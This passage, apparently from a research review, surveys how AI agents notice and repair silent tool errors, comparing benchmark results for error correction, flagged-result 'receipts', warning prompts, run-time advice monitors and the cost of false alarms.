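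| Model | Customer service: error corrected | Customer service: task passed | Function calling: error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 of 54 | 2 of 54 | 0 of 57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 54 | 36 of 54 | 6 of 57 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 27 of 54 | 50 of 54 | 14 of 57 |

GPT-6.1-sol corrected half of the customer-service errors, and GPT-5.5 corrected none. A benchmark that measured only task success would have shown a much smaller difference, since GPT-5.5 passed two-thirds of the tasks with the error still in place.

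These results are good evidence that one newer model repairs silent errors its predecessor left alone, but they cover a narrow set of tasks. The 54 runs come from 18 errors in 14 tasks, and all three models come from one company. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, so the fairest comparison is between the other two. Even GPT-6.1-sol did not repair half of the customer-service errors and three-quarters of the function-calling errors, although a correction was available for all of them.

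Size seems to matter less than other differences between models. In the same function-calling tasks, Gemma-4-31B corrected the error in 9 of 57 runs, while the much larger Qwen3-235B corrected none. But a small model can still do poorly on its own errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.7 percent of its mistaken steps in ordinary runs and corrected every error in 14.2 percent of the runs that contained any.

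A generally capable model can still fail to notice its errors. Hu and colleagues started six agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from points up to 25 steps after an error, without telling them about it. No agent noticed more than 44.0 percent of the errors or completed more than 25.5 percent of the tasks, even with three attempts. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9 percent of tasks on one benchmark from a clean start, but when it resumed its own failed runs, it noticed at most 18.5 percent of the errors.

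These low rates are consistent with the improvement in *SecondChance*. Hu and colleagues took their errors from failed runs and defined the original error as one the agent had not undone, so the test of Kimi-K3 excluded any error the model had repaired the first time.

Hu and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples in which an agent made a real mistake, carried on for a while and later recovered. On tasks outside the training set, the share of errors it noticed rose from 19.9 to 35.2 percent. Its success rate in three attempts from a clean start also rose, from 9.2 to 24.5 percent on one benchmark. Training on such examples may therefore help later models repair more silent errors, even if the errors become no easier to detect.

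## Whether adding a signal leads to repair

If silent errors persist because they lack a signal, adding one should make agents repair them more often. Attaching a note to a false value tests this more directly than an error message does, because the note leaves the value in place and changes only the information the agent has about it.

### Notes on suspicious results

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, built a program that checks each tool result before the agent reads it. The program doesn't use a language model. It learns what each tool normally returns from fault-free runs of ToolMaze's 400 tasks, and keeps a rule only if it held in every example. Besides recording which fields a tool returns and their types, it looks for patterns such as these:

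- A number is always positive, such as a price.
- A field repeats something from the request, such as a flight number.
- A field takes one of a few values, such as a currency code.
- Two numbers fit a fixed relation y = αx + β.
- One date never falls before another.

To keep the test fair, Panthi and Abdelfattah split the tasks into five groups and checked each group with rules learned from the other four. The five rule sets contain 15,041 rules in total and took less than two seconds to build.

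When a result breaks a rule, the program passes it on unchanged and adds a note, called a receipt, that names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could try. In one case, a weather tool returned text where the temperature should have been a whole number. The receipt named the field and listed two options: calling the same tool again or using another weather service. The agent could ignore the receipt. The options came from the benchmark's public list of substitutes, not from the solutions, and 91.5 percent of receipts in the main test listed at least two.

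The main test used 80 of ToolMaze's detour and multi-branch tasks, each with a silent fault. Half the faults were transient and half were permanent. Each model attempted every task once with receipts and once without. Both versions used the ToolMaze prompt that warns that tools may fail.

| Model | Completed without receipts | Completed with receipts | Only with | Only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
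| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 of 80 | 27 of 80 | 15 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 of 80 | 23 of 80 | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 of 80 | 25 of 80 | 21 | 1 |
| All four | 35 of 320 (10.9%) | 90 of 320 (28.1%) | 62 | 7 |

Completion rose by 17 percentage points (95 percent interval from 11 to 23). In a separate replication, the number of tasks completed by a fifth model, MiniMax M3, which is from another company, rose from 5 to 20. The tasks, faults and prompts were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that the receipts caused the improvement. Agents still failed 72 percent of the tasks with receipts.

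These models ran without extended reasoning. When the two DeepSeek models could reason at length before acting, receipts still raised their total from 27 to 55 of 160 tasks, so extra reasoning didn't remove the need for the signal.

Receipts helped less when the fault seldom stopped the agent from finishing. In retail tasks from τ-bench, when a fault gave an order an invalid status, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 6 of 50 tasks without receipts and 20 with them. When the fault instead made the payment differ from the price of the items, it completed 35 of 50 with or without receipts. With receipts, it completed nine tasks that it had failed without them, but failed nine others that it had completed.

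### Alarm, diagnosis and remedy

A receipt combines an alarm that something is wrong, a diagnosis of what is wrong and a list of remedies. Panthi and Abdelfattah tried to separate these three parts in further experiments, running each of the two DeepSeek models on 57 other tasks, giving 114 pairs of runs per comparison.

Naming the broken rule made no detectable difference. Agents completed 40 of the 114 runs when the receipt named the rule, and 43 when it said only that the result might be unreliable. Both versions included the list of tools. In another experiment, the list accounted for nearly all of the gain. Agents completed 29 runs with no warning, 30 with a general warning but no list, and 43 with both.

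In the experiment without the list, the warning appeared on every tool result, right or wrong, so the agent couldn't use it to tell which result to doubt. A warning without the list might still help if it appeared only on suspicious results, but Panthi and Abdelfattah didn't test that. When the warning included the list, agents completed 33 runs if it came with the suspicious result and 32 if it came with the next normal one, compared with 26 without a warning. With so few runs, these comparisons could easily miss a difference of less than about 18 points.

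The list probably helped by making the repair easier. None of the tool descriptions mentioned substitutes, so without the list an agent had to work out which other tool could do the same job. Some of the improvement in the main test may therefore have come from the repair being easier rather than the error being more visible. The experiment thus supports the claim that adding a signal leads to repair less strongly than the rise from 10.9 to 28.1 percent suggests.

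An agent that is told only that something is wrong may make a new plan based on the same wrong belief. On PlanBench-XL, for example, telling agents to keep exploring helped little. In a different set of tasks, correcting the false claim behind a faulty patch usually led agents to fix the linked defect. The tasks were too different to compare these results directly.

Even with the remedies listed, agents often did something else. After a receipt in the main test, they switched to a listed substitute 48.6 percent of the time, called some other tool 33.5 percent of the time and repeated the original call 14.0 percent of the time. In the remaining 3.9 percent of cases they made no further calls.

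### Faults from real incidents

ToolMaze's silent faults break common sense or basic logic, so they suit a program that checks for broken rules. To test the program on other errors, Panthi and Abdelfattah used eight types of fault based on Wu's record of incidents in a personal assistant. Someone who had not seen the program's rules wrote these faults.

In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the program caught 35 of 76 faults (46 percent). It caught 25 of the 30 faults (83 percent) that violated a rule about structured values, such as values shifted into the wrong fields, but only 6 of the 27 (22 percent) that corrupted the content of plausible text. It missed all eight results that had lost part of their content.

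Task completion didn't improve. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 54 of 80 tasks with or without receipts, and V4 Pro completed 52. Missed faults are one likely reason. Another is that about two-thirds of the runs succeeded without help, so there was less to gain.

The completion rate also does not capture some of the damage. The researchers could check 122 of the runs without receipts for the spread of a false value. The false value reached a later tool call or the final answer in at least 27 of them, and 17 of those 27 still passed.

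A program of this kind can add a signal only when the result conflicts with information it already has. It can make an easily missed contradiction obvious, but it can't flag a well-formed false sentence that breaks no rule. The silent errors that are hardest for an agent to detect are therefore often also the hardest to signal.

### General warnings in the prompt

An easier option is to warn the agent in advance, in its prompt, that tools can fail. The warning may lead the agent to look for an error, though it doesn't identify one. Three experiments with such prompts gave different results.

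In the broken-calculator experiment, Sun and colleagues told the models that the tool sometimes gives wrong answers and asked them to verify its output. GPT-3.5's accuracy with the faulty calculator rose from 23 to 53 percent, Command-R+'s from 57 to 76 percent and GPT-4's from 76 to 82 percent. Command-R's fell from 16 to 14 percent, but it rose from 29 to 42 percent when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

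Zhu and colleagues used a longer warning in ToolMaze. It told agents that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and to consider whether each value was present, sensible and of the right type. It also said that different combinations of tools might do the job, and that the agent should stop and report the problem if none could. These are the task success rates for five of the nine models, with transient faults:

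| Model | Silent, no warning | Silent, warning | Explicit, no warning | Explicit, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.75% | 43.25% | 59.75% | 65.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.75% | 27.75% | 49.00% | 75.50% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.00% | 14.75% | 60.00% | 66.25% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.25% | 9.50% | 42.25% | 48.75% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9.50% | 9.25% | 36.50% | 44.25% |

Gemini's success with silent faults rose more than sixfold, while MiniMax-M2.7's didn't change. Claude improved more on explicit faults than on silent ones. An explicit fault already has a signal, so the prompt must have changed how Claude responded to faults, whether or not it also helped Claude notice them.

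Kraishan's third experiment found no effect from telling the two Claude Haiku 4.5 models to "briefly check whether the result is what you expected" after every tool call. Across all faults, the noticing rate rose by 0.6 points for the instruct model and 2.5 points for the reasoning model, and both changes could be due to chance. For corrupted values, the noticing rate went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. Recovery and false alarms didn't change either.

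### Why the warnings had different effects

Kraishan suggests that a general instruction works when a model has to assess a single output, as in the calculator experiment, but becomes less effective when the agent is partway through a task and has a plan to follow. The ToolMaze results suggest that this explanation is incomplete, because those agents were also partway through tasks of five or more steps. A general instruction doesn't always help with single judgments either. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the household robot's object detector without step-by-step reasoning, the disclaimer didn't change either model's scores.

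The wording may matter more. ToolMaze's prompt included a warning that tools fail, a description of a bad result and instructions for handling one. Kraishan's extra line was only a request for a check. Kraishan's standard prompt also contained an instruction to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so even the comparison group had a hint that tools might go wrong. Sun and colleagues found some direct evidence that specific wording helps. In their household task, a checklist of possible failures raised Gemini's score on the robot's planned movements from 49 to 63, while the disclaimer raised it to 55. But the checklist didn't beat the disclaimer for every model or task.

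The choice of model could also explain the disagreement. The effect of ToolMaze's prompt on silent transient faults ranged from zero to 36 points, depending on the model. Kraishan tested the extra line on only one pair of small models from one family, so the null result may not hold for other models.

The errors also differed in whether checking could reveal them. A model can check a calculator by redoing the arithmetic, and common sense should expose ToolMaze's silent faults, but some of Kraishan's corrupted values conflicted with nothing else in the run, so checking would not reveal them. The studies also measured different outcomes, with Kraishan reporting how often models noticed an error and the other two reporting how often they gave correct answers or completed tasks. Running ToolMaze's prompt on Kraishan's tasks with several models would separate some of these explanations, but none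 of the three studies did this.

A specific signal can also help agents that already have a general warning. Both groups in the main test of receipts had ToolMaze's warning, and agents completed far more tasks when they also received receipts.

### Guidance during a run

Other systems watch the agent's behaviour and step in when it seems to have gone wrong. *Wink* describes one that Meta used with its programmers' coding agents. At fixed intervals, a language model reads the run so far and checks whether the agent has strayed from the user's instructions, is stuck in a loop or keeps making tool calls that fail. If it finds a problem, it inserts advice into the conversation. For example, it might tell an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file to use the copy it already has.

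Another language model judged 10,554 runs that had received advice. It counted an agent as recovered if the problem had stopped and the agent was making progress over the next 15 steps. By this measure, agents recovered in 90.9 percent of the runs with one intervention and 79.1 percent of those with several.

These rates overstate the effect of the advice, because some agents would have recovered without it. The group with one intervention is also skewed towards agents that recovered, since an agent that kept making the same mistake would probably have triggered another intervention and been counted in the other group. And an agent can stop looping without fixing the error that caused the loop.

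Meta's comparisons with runs that received no advice show smaller effects. In one, the monitor flagged a problem in 18.61 percent of its checks when it only watched and 15.14 percent when it also gave advice. In another, a 15-day trial on live traffic, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29 to 5.07 percent, and programmers had to step in 4.2 percent less often per session. That trial included sessions in which the monitor never found a problem, which dilutes the effect.

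Four members of the team read a random sample of runs without recovery and judged that the agent had ignored the advice in 37 percent of them. About 15 percent of all runs with advice ended without recovery, so if the sample is representative, agents ignored the advice and failed to recover in about 6 percent of runs with advice (0.15 × 0.37). The sample excludes runs that recovered, so it can't show how many agents ignored the advice and recovered anyway.

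*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested guidance more directly. Its system checks the agent's last five steps. If the agent's action has an invalid format, the system prompts the agent to correct it. If the agent is looping, stalled or reasoning from something it hasn't observed, the system explains the problem and adds up to five lessons from similar failures that agents had overcome. It then checks the next ten steps and saves a new lesson only if it judges that the agent has recovered.

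Sentry resolved 81.7 percent of 939 detected failures, according to its own assessment. The rate was 92.6 percent for invalid actions, 70.2 percent for unfounded reasoning and 64.0 percent for a lack of progress. Invalid actions usually come with a clear test of whether the correction worked.

To find out how much of this the advice caused, Ji and colleagues copied the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry was about to give advice. One copy received the advice and the other continued without it. Within ten steps, 60.5 percent of the copies with advice had recovered, compared with 33.5 percent of those without. The copy with advice also got a better final score in 74 pairs, a worse score in 25, and the same score in 101.

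This experiment supports the causal claim better than Wink's recovery rates do, and it shows that a third of the agents needed no help. But it tests a diagnosis and remedies together, on failures already visible in the agent's behaviour. The agent was a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Sentry also improved the larger GPT-OSS-120B's results on two benchmarks, but neither model's results show how much a frontier model would gain.

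Matching the advice to a diagnosis made a clear difference on WebShop, a simulated online shop, unlike in the receipt experiments. The average score was 0.170 without help, 0.295 with Sentry but no saved lessons, 0.316 with lessons chosen without regard to the diagnosed problem, and 0.468 with the full system. Matching may have helped more here because a stalled agent can have many different problems, while most of ToolMaze's faults have the same few remedies.

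Ji and colleagues also tested their own version of Wink, using the same small model as both agent and monitor. It raised the WebShop score to 0.264 but slightly lowered the score on a set of programming tasks. This is a weak test of Meta's system because Meta's monitor used a more capable model.

### False alarms

Any monitor sometimes interrupts an agent that is doing well. Ji and colleagues describe this happening with AgentGuard, an earlier monitor that uses fixed rules to warn an agent when its actions seem to have no effect. The warning got one agent out of a loop of useless searches. In another task, an agent had correctly selected a product's options, but the page looked unchanged, so the same warning appeared. The agent then left the page and bought the product without the options.

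Giving an agent too much advice can be worse than giving it none. When Ji and colleagues made Sentry give advice at every scheduled check, whether or not it had found a problem, the WebShop score fell to 0.136, below the unaided agent's 0.170. In a test with a fixed set of saved lessons, keeping them all permanently in the agent's view also lowered the score, from 0.364 to 0.296.

General warnings can have a similar drawback. In the calculator experiment, Sun and colleagues found that the smaller models rejected many correct outputs when prompted to be suspicious. Zhu and colleagues used their warning only in runs with a fault, so the gains in ToolMaze don't show whether the warning also makes agents distrust good results.

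Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long run. In an audit, Panthi and Abdelfattah's program caught 79.6 percent of ToolMaze's silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.39 percent of normal results. If false alarms were independent, a run with ten normal results would have a 13 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.9861¹⁰). In practice, 14 of 114 fault-free runs had at least one. If only one result in 100 were faulty, the program would flag 0.80 percent of all results correctly and 1.38 percent wrongly, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

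These false alarms did no measurable harm overall. Agents completed 74 of the 114 fault-free runs both with and without the program, though five runs succeeded only with it and five only without. The uncertainty still matters where faults are rare. Let π be the share of runs with a silent fault, and take the pessimistic end of both intervals, a gain of 11.25 points in faulty runs and a loss of 5.26 points in normal ones. The program then helps on balance only if

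11.25π > 5.26(1 − π), or π > 0.32

With the central estimates, a gain of 17 points and no loss, it would help at any rate of faults.

Advice can disrupt an agent even when the alarm is correct. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) distinguishes recoveries, where only the run with an intervention succeeds, from disruptions, where only the run without one does. One setting had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, and the harm was concentrated where agents usually succeeded without help.

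Let f be the share of runs that fail without help, r the share of those that an intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it disrupts. The success rate changes by

f × r − (1 − f) × d

which is positive only if f > d / (r + d). In the main test of receipts, r was 62/285, or 22 percent, and d was 7/35, or 20 percent. At those rates, receipts would help only if agents failed more than about 48 percent of runs without them. They failed 89 percent, so the gain was large. The estimate of d rests on only 35 runs, and some of the seven losses may be random variation, but the formula explains why the same monitor can help on hard tasks and do harm on easy ones.

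Monitors that stop a run or withhold its answer, instead of giving advice, can appear accurate just by intervening often. One in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) withheld GPT-4o mini's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. It withheld answers in 33.5 percent of tasks, and the share of tasks ending in a wrong answer fell from 55.8 to 32.8 percent. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered that share to 37.1 percent, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from telling right answers from wrong ones.

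*Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a monitor that learns when to intervene while keeping its mistakes within a set limit. With a small coding agent, it reduced the text the model processed by 34 percent and raised the share of correct outputs from 18.33 to 21.59 percent, with a false-positive rate of 13.64 percent. These figures imply that, out of every 120 runs, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. It repaired none of the runs it stopped, so the agent solved 19 tasks instead of the 22 it would have solved alone.
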